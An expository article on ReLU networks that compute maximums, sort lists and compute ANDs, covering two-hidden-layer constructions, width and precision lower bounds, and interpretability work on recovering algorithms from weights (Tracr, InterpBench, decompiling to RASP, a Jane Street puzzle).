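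Bakaev and colleagues presented their result at STOC, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2026. The computer searches and the general theorem are so far only preprints, but the theorem has more support than most preprints because its authors had one of the two proofs translated into Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the translation with little human help. Lean can confirm a proof but not that the statement is the intended one, so the authors checked by hand that the translation's definitions and statements match the paper's.

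### Six numbers around a hexagon

A solution to the linear equations proves that a network works, but the reason is hard to see from a list of coefficients. The preprint *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a formula for six numbers that is symmetric enough for a person to check. Myrisiotis also found the formula by computer search, but proved it without a computer.

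Place x₀ to x₅ around a hexagon, so that position 5 is next to position 0. The first hidden layer provides twelve maxima:

- μ(i) = max(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), the larger of two neighbours;
- δ(i) = max(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₊₁), the larger of the two numbers on either side of position i.

No unit compares opposite corners. The second layer uses 39 combinations of these maxima. Twelve times the largest input equals 2(μ(0) + … + μ(5)) plus the absolute values of 21 combinations, minus the absolute values of the other 18. The table lists all 39, with the total of their absolute values for the input (6, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3). Positions wrap around, so μ(7) means μ(1).

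| Combination | Values of i | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2μ(i) − 2μ(i+2) | 0 to 5 | + | 16 |
| μ(i+2) + μ(i+5) − μ(i+1) − μ(i+4) | 0 to 2 | + | 4 |
| μ(i+1) + μ(i+2) − μ(i+4) − μ(i+5) | 0 to 2 | − | 6 |
| μ(i+1) + μ(i+5) − μ(i+2) − μ(i+4) | 0 to 2 | − | 4 |
| δ(i) − μ(i) − μ(i+1) + μ(i+3) | 0 to 5 | + | 11 |
| δ(i) − μ(i−1) − μ(i−2) + μ(i+2) | 0 to 5 | + | 13 |
| δ(i) − μ(i−1) − μ(i+1) + μ(i+3) | 0 to 5 | − | 11 |
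| δ(i) − μ(i) − μ(i−2) + μ(i+2) | 0 to 5 | − | 11 |

For this input, the six neighbour maxima μ(0) to μ(5) are 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 6. Their sum is 30, and twice that is 60. The table contributes 16 + 4 − 6 − 4 + 11 + 13 − 11 − 11 = 12. Dividing the total, 72, by 12 gives 6, the largest input.

The neighbour maxima fall short of 6 by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0, a total of 6. Twice the sum of the maxima is therefore 12 below the target of 72, so the absolute values must contribute exactly 12. Myrisiotis proves that they always contribute twice the total shortfall.

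Much of his proof consists of local cancellations. In the example, x₂ = 5 is larger than both its neighbours, so μ(1) and μ(2) are both 5. As a result, the four combinations that contain δ(2) have absolute values 1 and 5 with plus signs and 1 and 5 with minus signs, so they cancel.

Unwanted kinks cancel in the same way. At this input, μ(1) + μ(2) − μ(4) − μ(5) = 5 + 5 − 4 − 6 = 0, so the absolute value of this combination is at its kink. The maximum has no kink there, since it stays at 6 when x₄ changes slightly. If x₄ rises from 4 to 4.1, the combination falls to −0.1 and its term lowers the total by 0.1. But δ(1) − μ(1) − μ(2) + μ(4) rises from 0 to 0.1, and its term raises the total by 0.1. If x₄ falls to 3.9 instead, the two combinations are 0.1 and −0.1, and their terms still cancel.

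The network has 17 units in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second. One way to count the first layer uses max(xₐ, x_b) = x_b + ReLU(xₐ − x_b). Each of the twelve maxima needs one unit for the difference, plus the value x_b. Every compared pair includes position 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the layer only has to carry these four inputs. Two units carry x₁, and each of the other three inputs takes one more unit, which reverses a difference already in the layer, as in x₂ = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The total is 12 + 2 + 3 = 17. In the second layer, each of the 39 combinations F needs one unit, because |F| = 2 ReLU(F) − F. The remaining terms combine into (μ(1) + μ(2) + μ(3))/3, which two more units carry, for a total of 39 + 2 = 41.

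A tournament for six numbers has three hidden layers but only 17 units, compared with 58 in the hexagon network. Each later layer of a tournament holds the maximums of larger groups of inputs. No unit in the hexagon network's second layer holds the maximum of three or more inputs, so someone looking for a tournament in its weights would not find one.

### Building a simplex from pyramids

The general proof represents functions as shapes. A linear function such as 2x + 3y becomes the point (2, 3), and the maximum of several linear functions becomes the smallest convex shape that contains their points. The maximum of three numbers becomes a triangle, the maximum of four becomes a tetrahedron, and the maximum of N becomes a simplex, the corresponding shape with N corners.

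Network operations become operations on shapes. The function ReLU(2x + 3y) = max(0, 2x + 3y) corresponds to the line segment from the origin to (2, 3). Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. Two segments in different directions therefore make a parallelogram, and three can make a slanted box, so one hidden layer can produce only sums and differences of such boxes. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to taking the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes, so a second hidden layer can turn a box and a point into a pyramid. The problem is then to build a simplex by adding and subtracting "paramids", Brunck and colleagues' name for pyramids whose bases are slanted boxes.

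They can also cut shapes without adding layers. If a cut divides a shape in two, the function of the whole shape is the sum of the functions of the two pieces minus the function of the cut. For example, the segment from 0 to 2 represents max(0, 2x). Cutting it at 1 leaves one piece that represents max(0, x) and another that represents max(x, 2x). The cut is the single point 1, which represents x. For x = 3, the formula gives 3 + 6 − 3 = 6, which matches max(0, 2x).

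The more concrete of the two proofs starts with a simplex centred at the origin and enlarged by a factor of N, and cuts it wherever a coordinate is zero. For N = 3, this divides a large triangle into three triangles of the original size and three parallelograms. The parallelograms need only one hidden layer. For larger N, every piece that is not a copy of the original simplex is a sum of simplices with fewer corners, which correspond to maxima of fewer numbers. The proof has already given two-layer networks for those maxima.

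Next, Brunck and colleagues give each piece a weight and match these weights with a collection of pyramids, each counted with a plus or minus sign. At almost every point, the signs of the pyramids that contain it add up to the weight of the piece in which it lies. To prove this, they treat the point's coordinates as the steps of a walk towards a target level. All the walks cancel except those that step up whenever they are below the target and down whenever they are above it.

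For N = 3, each parallelogram has weight 1 and each small triangle has weight −2. The three small triangles together amount to −6 copies of the original triangle, so dividing by −6 expresses the original in terms of pyramids and simpler shapes. For general N, the proof divides by N! and uses N! × 2ᴺ⁻² pyramids. For six numbers, this means 11,520 pyramids, not counting those for the smaller maxima.

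The human authors planned this proof and used Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, to calculate small cases, look for patterns and propose the constructions behind its two main lemmas. The other proof uses homological algebra, which studies when a collection of surfaces forms the boundary of something solid. ChatGPT models made the largest AI contributions to it, including a key step that doubles each shape and divides it into copies of the original.

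### The price in units

*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026), another preprint, replaces the step-by-step recursion with a single formula. Zimmermann describes his construction as a simplification of the one by Brunck and colleagues, which he knew from an unpublished draft, so the two are not independent discoveries, even though Brunck and colleagues list his proof as concurrent work. He found his proof with the AI tools Claude Code and Codex. Both proofs have been checked in Lean.

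Zimmermann calls his network the *Caterpillar Net*, after a kind of tree diagram in which every point lies on a central path or is attached directly to it. The first hidden layer has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 units, most of which compare pairs of inputs. The second layer needs units for every way of arranging all but one of the inputs as a caterpillar, with three options for each connection. Its width is at most 2 to the power of a constant times N log N. He estimates that applying the recursive construction directly would require a width of about 2 to the power of a constant times N².

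| Numbers | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: total units | Caterpillar Net: first layer | Caterpillar Net: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 314 |
| 6 | 3 | 17 | 22 | 315,872 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 37 | 497 million |
| 10 | 4 | 31 | 56 | 1.25 trillion |

These figures come from a general formula that doesn't look for the smallest network. For six numbers, the formula gives 315,872 units in the second layer, while the hexagon network has 41. The weights are also hard to obtain, because Zimmermann's rule for them averages over an enormous number of possible solutions. He concedes that nobody could carry it out for large N, so although the general theorem guarantees that a network exists, nobody can write it down in practice for most N.

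Lower bounds show that some of this size is unavoidable. Safran proves that a network with two hidden layers needs about N²/8 units in its wider layer to compute the maximum of N inputs. The maximum has a kink for every pair of inputs, where one overtakes the other as the largest, and each first-layer unit can account for at most one pair. If the first layer is too narrow, a theorem about graphs guarantees that there are three inputs among which it accounts for no pair. Safran sets all the other inputs to very negative values, so that as these three vary, each first-layer unit either always passes its total along or always outputs zero. The first layer then acts as an affine map, so the second would have to compute the maximum of three numbers alone, which a single hidden layer cannot do.

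For 1,000 numbers, this bound is 124,749 units, whereas the widest layer of a tournament has 1,500. According to Zimmermann, Lu (2026) has since raised the minimum for the first layer to N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 498,167 units for 1,000 numbers. The first layer of the Caterpillar Net has 500,501, so it is already close to the minimum. Zimmermann found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with N, so the second layer's large width could reflect the methods of construction more than the problem.

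Safran's argument also works for deeper networks, because it removes one layer at a time. With h hidden layers, the width must be at least

0.1 × N^(1 + 1/(2ʰ⁻¹ − 1)),

provided that N is large enough for the number of layers. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. For 65,536 numbers, three hidden layers need a width of at least about 264,000. A tournament has sixteen layers, but its widest has only 98,304 units.

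### The price in precision

The hexagon network has weights that are multiples of 1/6, which standard floating-point format cannot store exactly. Every floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2, so it is also a decimal fraction, as 3/8 = 0.375 is, and the bound of Averkov, Hojny and Merkert applies. A network with floating-point weights therefore needs at least log₃ N hidden layers to compute the maximum of N numbers exactly, even if the computer runs it without rounding. Two hidden layers are not enough for ten or more numbers. For 1,000 numbers, the network needs at least seven, and the tournament, whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, has ten.

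Two hidden layers are therefore enough in the theorem's ideal arithmetic, but not with the weights that computers normally store. A partial workaround is to scale all the weights up to whole numbers and divide once at the end, which works because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any positive c. The hexagon network then returns six times the maximum, or 36 for the input above, and the user divides by 6.

This stops working for long lists because the factor becomes too large. Averkov and colleagues prove that if a prime number p divides none of the denominators of a network's weights, the network needs at least log_p N hidden layers. So in a network with two hidden layers, every prime whose square is less than N must divide at least one denominator. For 10,000 numbers, these are all the primes below 100, and their product is about 2.3 × 10³⁶. The whole-number version would return the maximum multiplied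 by at least this product. Even when the maximum is 1, writing the result exactly takes about 120 binary digits, and double precision keeps only 53.

In general, the weights need at least about √N bits of precision. Brunck and colleagues show that the number of bits needed grows no faster than a fixed power of N.

### Sorting with two hidden layers

The value at each position in a sorted list is a continuous piecewise linear function of the inputs, so by the general theorem a network with two hidden layers can compute it. N such networks side by side sort a list of N numbers. Sorting three or more numbers requires at least two hidden layers, because the last position holds their maximum, which a network with one hidden layer cannot compute.

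The hexagon network gives an explicit way to sort four numbers in two hidden layers. Let Sₖ be the sum of the k largest numbers, which is also the largest of all sums of k of them. In descending order, the sorted numbers are S₁, S₂ − S₁, S₃ − S₂ and S₄ − S₃. Four numbers form six pairs, so S₂ is the maximum of six sums, which the hexagon network computes in two hidden layers. S₁ is the maximum of four numbers, which a tournament computes in two hidden layers. A tournament also works for S₃, because S₃ equals the total minus the smallest number, or S₄ + max(−x₁, −x₂, −x₃, −x₄).

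For the list (5, −1, 2, 7), the six pair sums are 4, 7, 12, 1, 6 and 9. This gives S₁ = 7, S₂ = 12, S₃ = 13 + 1 = 14 and S₄ = 13, so the entries in descending order are 7, 5, 2 and −1.

The first hidden layer needs 31 units, with 17 for the hexagon network, six for each of the two tournaments and two to carry the total. The second needs 41 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 49 units. The network has 80 units in two hidden layers, compared with 24 units in three layers for bitonic sort.

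This method quickly becomes impractical for longer lists. To find the eighth-largest of sixteen numbers, a network would need to compute the maximum of 12,870 of these sums. Lower bounds for the maximum also apply to sorting, because a sorted list contains the maximum. By Safran's bound, a network that sorts 16,384 numbers in two hidden layers needs at least 33 million units in one of those layers, compared with about 3.4 million in the whole bitonic network.

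The theorem also covers the maximum-flow problem, but it does not bound the size of the network. It is therefore consistent with Hertrich and Sering's view that no shallow network of polynomial size is likely to solve the problem.

### Approximate answers need fewer units

Exact computation takes a large network partly because the network must get every near-tie right. Dutta and colleagues, whose two-layer network selects the median of N numbers by comparing all pairs, also built a narrower network whose output is usually close to the median. Its width grows only in proportion to N, and it has 45 hidden layers for any N. For inputs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its expected squared error can be made as close as desired to a limit that shrinks exponentially with a power of N.

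They explain the idea with the maximum. The network first finds the largest entry in a sample of √N entries, which takes only about N units even when it compares all pairs. It then sets every entry in the full list below that value to zero, which on average leaves about √N entries. Repeating this with a sample of N^0.4 of the remaining entries leaves roughly N^0.1. For 10,000 numbers, about 100 entries remain after the first round and two or three after the second.

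The survivors can be anywhere in the list, and a ReLU network cannot pick out only the nonzero entries. Dutta and colleagues therefore add up the entries in groups of positions to make a much shorter list, so that two survivors rarely land in the same place. The network can then compare all pairs in the short list. For the median, it keeps the entries in a window around the middle and needs four rounds. Dutta and colleagues did not try to minimise the depth, and they expect that fewer than 45 layers would be enough.

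An exact median is at least as hard to compute as an exact maximum, because adding m − 1 ones to a list of m numbers between 0 and 1 makes the median of the new list equal to the maximum of the original. Dutta and colleagues combine a general version of this argument with Safran's bound to conclude that, with any fixed number of layers, the width of an exact network must grow faster than N. Their approximate network has a width proportional to N.

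For 45 hidden layers, however, Safran's bound applies only to lists of at least 2^(2⁴⁶) entries, a number with about 21 trillion digits. No list that long could exist, so at that depth the proven gap between exact and approximate computation doesn't apply to any possible list. Even for lists that long, the bound only requires a width proportional to the list length N raised to a power that exceeds 1 by less than one part in 17 trillion.

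## Can an algorithm be read back out of the weights?

Huybrechs understands his sorting network because he designed it. Suppose an investigator has only the weights of the version for four numbers and doesn't know that it sorts. The first hidden layer is easy to read, because each unit uses only one or two inputs. For example, a unit with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The investigator needs these results to read the second layer. Using them, the investigator can see that the unit described earlier, with its six weights of 1 and −1, subtracts the larger of x₃ and x₄ from the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The investigator can then read each later layer in the same way, up to the output.

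The weights also show how many wires there are. The matrix between two hidden layers has eight rows, but its rank is four, so only four independent numbers pass from one layer to the next. The rank doesn't determine which four, because the sum and difference of two wires carry the same information as the two wires. An investigator would probably choose the four that make the weights simplest, which works here because the builder also chose simple weights.

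### The same answers from different networks

An investigator who can run a network but not see inside it has much less evidence about which algorithm it uses. A sorter that counts ranks and a sorter made of comparators give the same output for every list of whole numbers in the range the rank counter was built for, but their outputs can differ outside that range. Given (12, 2), a comparator returns (2, 12), while the rank counter described earlier, built for numbers from 0 to 10, returns (4, 12). The error occurs because subtracting 10 does not fully remove the 12 from the wrong position.

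A six-number tournament and the hexagon network of the last section both return the maximum of every list, so their outputs can't tell them apart. Their activations differ because the tournament's first layer compares three pairs of inputs, while the hexagon network's first layer compares twelve pairs.

An *intervention* changes a unit's output while the network runs, to show how the rest of the network uses that output. Both networks can contain a unit that computes ReLU(x₃ − x₂). If we number the inputs from x₀ to x₅, this unit outputs 0 for the list (6, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3) and 4 for (6, 2, 5, 9, 4, 3). We then run each network on the first list but set this unit to 4. In the tournament, no other unit reads x₃, so the network acts as if x₃ were 9 and returns 9. In the hexagon network, three other comparisons read x₃ and still have their results for x₃ = 1. The unwanted terms no longer cancel,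 and the output is 47/6, or about 7.83, which is in neither list.

### When a function fixes the weights

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights even if they have the same number of layers and units. The larger of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y), and also x + ReLU(y − x). Each formula gives a network with three hidden units, one for the ReLU term and two to carry the variable added to it. Reordering or rescaling the units does not turn one network into the other.

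For some networks, however, the function does determine the weights. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) constructs such a network for every architecture with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and no hidden layer wider than the layer before it. Any other "general" network with the same architecture that computes the same function as the constructed one on a bounded open region of inputs must have the same weights, apart from the order of the units and positive rescaling.

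The word "general" excludes degenerate cases, such as two units whose totals are multiples of each other. Almost all choices of weights are general, but the three-unit networks for the maximum are not, because they carry a number y using one unit for y and another for −y. They are also wider than their input.

The proof recovers the weights from the places where the output has a kink. With two inputs, a unit in the first hidden layer has its kink along a straight line across the whole input region. This line determines the unit's weights and bias, up to scale. The kinks of later units bend where they cross the kinks of earlier ones, so the bends help identify which layer each kink belongs to.

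A later unit may happen to have a straight kink too. To distinguish such kinks from first-layer ones, Phuong and Lampert design their network so that every first-layer kink has a chain of later kinks that depend on it, one in each later hidden layer. Only a first-layer unit can have a chain that long. After recovering the first layer, they treat its outputs as the inputs of a shorter network and repeat the argument. They also ensure that every layer has at least one active unit for every input, because a layer of zeros would hide all the kinks before it.

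An investigator cannot use the theorem to choose between the tournament and the hexagon network, because they have different depths. The theorem also does not cover Huybrechs's sorter, whose hidden layers are twice as wide as its input and whose weights are mostly zero. Phuong and Lampert guarantee only one special network for each architecture, and they conjecture that the result fails for architectures with growing widths. They add that many more sets of weights may compute *nearly* the same function. This matters a lot in practice, because tests on finitely many inputs cannot establish that two unknown functions are exactly equal.

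### Many explanations of one small network

Someone who knows every weight in a network may still find several algorithms that seem to fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small, so they could test every *circuit*, meaning every part of it that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers when the rest of the network was deleted. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistently with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

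They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching for units whose activations could represent the algorithms' intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced activations with their values on other inputs and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

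The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

Some of these explanations pass because the tests are lenient. The two-unit XOR network from the first section, ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), shows how this happens. Its first unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). We could call it an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "true". The second unit is an AND gate, so the network seems to compute "OR but not AND".

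The first unit adds its inputs, so it outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), where an OR gate would output 1. If we set the unit to 1 for that input, the network returns 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. An exact comparison of the network's outputs detects this change. A test that only checks whether the output is above ½ does not, because both values are below ½, so the OR label passes all such tests.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the network, even if other explanations predict this equally well. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to control a network, but it doesn't establish whether the network runs a tournament.

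### Jane Street's puzzle

Networks with a known design allow a direct test of whether people can recover that design from the weights. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a hand-designed ReLU network that the trading firm released as a puzzle in February 2025, with all its weights. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost all texts. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a blog post by a solver, reports that it has 55 inputs and 2,720 hidden layers.

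A university student named Alex saw that the weights were whole numbers and concluded that nobody had trained the network. Jane Street had suggested starting with the last two layers. There he found 48 units that compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target t, three units and their output weights compute

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

which is 1 if v = t and 0 for every other whole number. (At v = t + ½ it is ½.) The output adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is 1 only if all the numbers match. Alex could read the targets directly from the biases.

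He could not trace the remaining layers by hand, so he tried to search for a matching input automatically. He translated the network into linear constraints with a yes/no variable for each ReLU, but the solver did not finish. Many units only copied a value. Merging these and other redundant units reduced the network from about two million units to 75,000, which was still too many. He then calculated the range of values each unit could take and switched to a program that solves logical formulas. That program reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, then made no further progress.

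Alex eventually asked himself what a person might build that no solver could undo, and thought of a hash function, which turns a text into a number in a way that is very hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated every 48 layers, 32 times in all, as they might if the network carried out many similar rounds of calculation. He ran the same text through the network and several standard hash functions, and the 16 numbers matched the output of one called MD5. The puzzle's designer had left hints that the answer was two English words, so Alex could try pairs of words until one, "bitter lesson", had the right hash.

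The network's output matched MD5 in a few cases, but Alex noticed that it gives the wrong hash for texts of more than 32 characters. To find out why, he recorded the values each variable took as an ordinary MD5 program ran, then searched the network for units that produced the same values. He traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text. A length of 384 bits should become the four numbers 128, 1, 0 and 0, but the network stores 384, 0, 0 and 0.

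Jane Street had chosen every weight but had not intended this fault, so Alex's description of the network was more accurate than its builders' specification. He could write this description because MD5 is a published algorithm that he could run alongside the network. For an unfamiliar algorithm, he would have had nothing to compare the units with.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers need many networks with known designs to measure how well interpretability methods work. They produce these networks by compiling programs into *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols. Its attention layers bring information to each position from other positions, and its other layers apply a small feedforward network to each position separately.

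In 2021, Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to these layers. *Select* chooses which positions each position reads from, *aggregate* combines the values read, and other instructions work on each position separately. A RASP program can sort a list of distinct numbers by rank, like the ReLU network described earlier. Each position selects the entries smaller than its own and counts them to get its entry's rank. Position k then selects the entry with rank k and copies it.

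*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the compiler encodes each program's selections as attention matrices and uses lookup tables for functions with finitely many possible inputs. It approximates other continuous functions to a chosen accuracy, so not every compiled program is exact.

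Because the program is known, a researcher can compare it with an interpretability tool's explanation of the compiled network. *TracrBench* contains 121 RASP programs for such tests, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a dataset of programs written by GPT-4. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) proposes training a model on pairs of programs and compiled weights to translate weights back into code.

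### Are compiled networks too clean?

A method that succeeds on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones. In trained networks, features often share units, which is called superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that Tracr's transformers have no superposition and that most of their weights and activations are zero. A method could do well on them just by ignoring the zeros. Tracr's developers had already used gradient descent to compress their transformers so that features had to share space, but Gupta and colleagues reply that this leaves the structure unchanged and that parts which were entirely zero remain so.

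They instead train new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They match each part of the compiled transformer to a part of the new one, which also has spare parts. They then replace the activation of a matched part with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the compiled transformer, and train the new transformer's output to match the compiled one's. They also replace the activations of spare parts and train the new transformer to keep its output unchanged. Without this last step, which earlier work had left out, the spare parts often influenced the answer.

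The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in the language model GPT-2. In a sample layer, InterpBench's weights are distributed much more like an ordinarily trained transformer's than Tracr's are. Circuit-finding methods also behave more like they do on ordinary transformers when run on InterpBench than when run on Tracr's models.

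Gupta and colleagues tested five such methods on 16 of the transformers, scoring each by how well it ranked the connections in the known circuit above all others. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which parts to keep. If one score were drawn at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, including some of Tracr's, had found no clear difference between the two methods.

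Edge attribution patching saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of every connection instead of removing connections one by one. The basic version did poorly, but a refined version that averages gradients at several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that the benchmark's transformers had very small gradients, which may have made the gradient methods look worse. The gradients were possibly small because the team had trained the transformers until they passed every replacement test.

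The more realistic weights also make the known answer less certain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of parts the algorithm should not need with their averages, the output did not change, as intended. Replacing them with zeros sometimes changed it. They concede that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks side by side because the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

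Each InterpBench transformer is also very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard because they expect methods that fail on it to fail on large language models too. Success on it is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on those models.

### Reading programs from ordinary training

Researchers can also answer the objection by studying networks that nobody has steered towards a known design. Stephen Casper trained two networks on secret labelling rules and challenged readers to recover the rules. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports solutions to both, and confirmation of the first. But a network could compute the same labels in several ways, so recovering the correct rule doesn't confirm an account of the network's mechanism.

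In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers after ordinary training. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path through the layers. This program does exactly what the transformer does if one rescaling step can be made linear, but it can be very long. They then delete whatever has little effect on the predictions and replace the remaining matrices with simple instructions where possible. For one transformer that finds the most frequent character in a text, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

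The sorting program that Huang and colleagues recovered writes the sorted list one number at a time, each time finding the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15, and stops when no larger number is left. It uses neither comparators nor ranks. One step did not match any instruction in their library, so they worked out what it does by inspecting its outputs for sample inputs.

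An extraction counted as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. The transformers were trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols, and the table compares extraction success between those that still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 symbols and those that didn't.

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
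|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as matching brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues take the failures on the right of the table as a sign that those transformers had not learned a short program. The five failures among the formal languages weaken that inference. The method recovered similar programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but failed for a depth of 3 because the rescaling step could not be made linear. That failure does not show whether the transformer had learned a short program. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss such programs, but think this is uncommon.

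A program with a 90% match can also be wrong on one input in ten. For a hand-built sorter, an investigator can prove from the weights that every comparator works and that the arrangement sorts every list. Huang and colleagues' programs come from the transformer's own weights, so they are better evidence about its mechanism than a program that only gives the same answers. However, they are still approximate descriptions after the simplification.

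## Can hand construction explain dense networks?

Nearly all the weights in Huybrechs's sorting network are zero, and each nonzero weight serves one purpose. In an ordinary trained network, most weights are nonzero, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated features of the input. Researchers have designed networks whose units also serve many purposes, and have looked for the same designs in trained weights.

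### More features than units

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A layer uses *superposition* if it represents or computes more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

A single unit can store two features if both are usually zero. If f and g are never negative and a layer stores only h = f − g, the next layer can read f as ReLU(h) and g as ReLU(−h). For f = 3 and g = 0, the readings are 3 and 0, and for f = 0 and g = 2, they are 0 and 2. But for f = 3 and g = 2, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which are both wrong. Such errors, called *interference*, become rarer as the features become sparser (nonzero less often). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that ReLU readings of two features in one dimension become almost perfect as sparsity increases,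 whereas any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A unit can respond to several features without superposition. For example, if two units hold f + g and f − g, each responds to both features, but half their sum is exactly f and half their difference is exactly g. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and how well a decoder can read the features back.

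### Every AND at once

Computing new features with shared units is harder than storing them. A standard test has m inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks for the AND of every pair. With one unit per pair, computing ReLU(x + y − 1), a network for 1,000 inputs needs 499,500 units. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, need far fewer if only a few inputs are active, meaning equal to 1, at the same time. Their construction has three steps:

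1. Each unit reads each input with weight 1 with probability p, and otherwise gives it weight 0.
2. Every unit has bias −1, so it outputs the number of active inputs that it reads minus 1, or 0 if it reads none.
3. To read the AND of a pair, the output layer averages all the units that read both inputs.

With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 units and p = 0.1, an average of 100 units read both inputs of a given pair, and about ten of those also read any particular third input. If only x₁ and x₂ are active, all the units for that pair output 1, so its reading is 1. For x₁ and x₃, only the ten or so units that also read x₂ output 1, so the reading is about 0.1 instead of 0. For x₃ and x₄, only about 1% of the units, those that also read both x₁ and x₂, output 1, so the reading is about 0.01. Each further active input adds about 0.1 to the reading of any pair that contains x₁ or x₂, so the method works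 only if few inputs are active.

This network has a fiftieth as many units as the network with one unit per pair, but it uses about 100 output weights for each AND, or 50 million in total, compared with 1.5 million nonzero weights in the other network.

For m inputs, a fixed number of them active, and an allowed error ε, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² is enough. This width eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but because of the eighth power, it is smaller than the number of pairs only above roughly 400,000 inputs (taking natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and ε = 0.1). If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows like √m/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives m^(2/3), which is the growth rate in their theorem for deep networks.) Errors would build up in a deep network, so they put an error-correcting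 layer after each layer of ANDs. The network's output is then correct to within a small error for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

### Fourteen units for 28 ANDs

A regular assignment of inputs to units gives an example small enough to check. Eight inputs sit at the corners of a cube, and each of 14 units takes four of them as input. Six units cover the faces, six cover the rectangles formed by two diagonally opposite edges, and two cover sets of four corners with no edges between them. Any two corners share exactly three units, and any three corners share exactly one. Each unit has bias −1, and the readout for a pair is the average of the outputs of its three shared units.

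The three units for a pair cover each of the other six corners once. So if one input of the pair is active, each active input outside the pair adds 1 to exactly one of the three units and ⅓ to the reading. The table gives the readings for all cases.

| Active inputs in total | Both of the pair active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 or ⅓ |
| 3 | 4/3 | ⅔ | 0 or ⅓ |
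| 4 | 5/3 | 1 | ⅓ or ⅔ |

With at most three active inputs, the reading r for an AND is at least 1 if the AND is true and at most ⅔ if it is false, so ReLU(3r − 2) − ReLU(3r − 3) is exactly 1 for a true AND and 0 for a false one. With four active inputs, r can be 1 for a false AND, the same as for a true AND when two inputs are active, so no fixed threshold can separate true ANDs from false ones in both cases.

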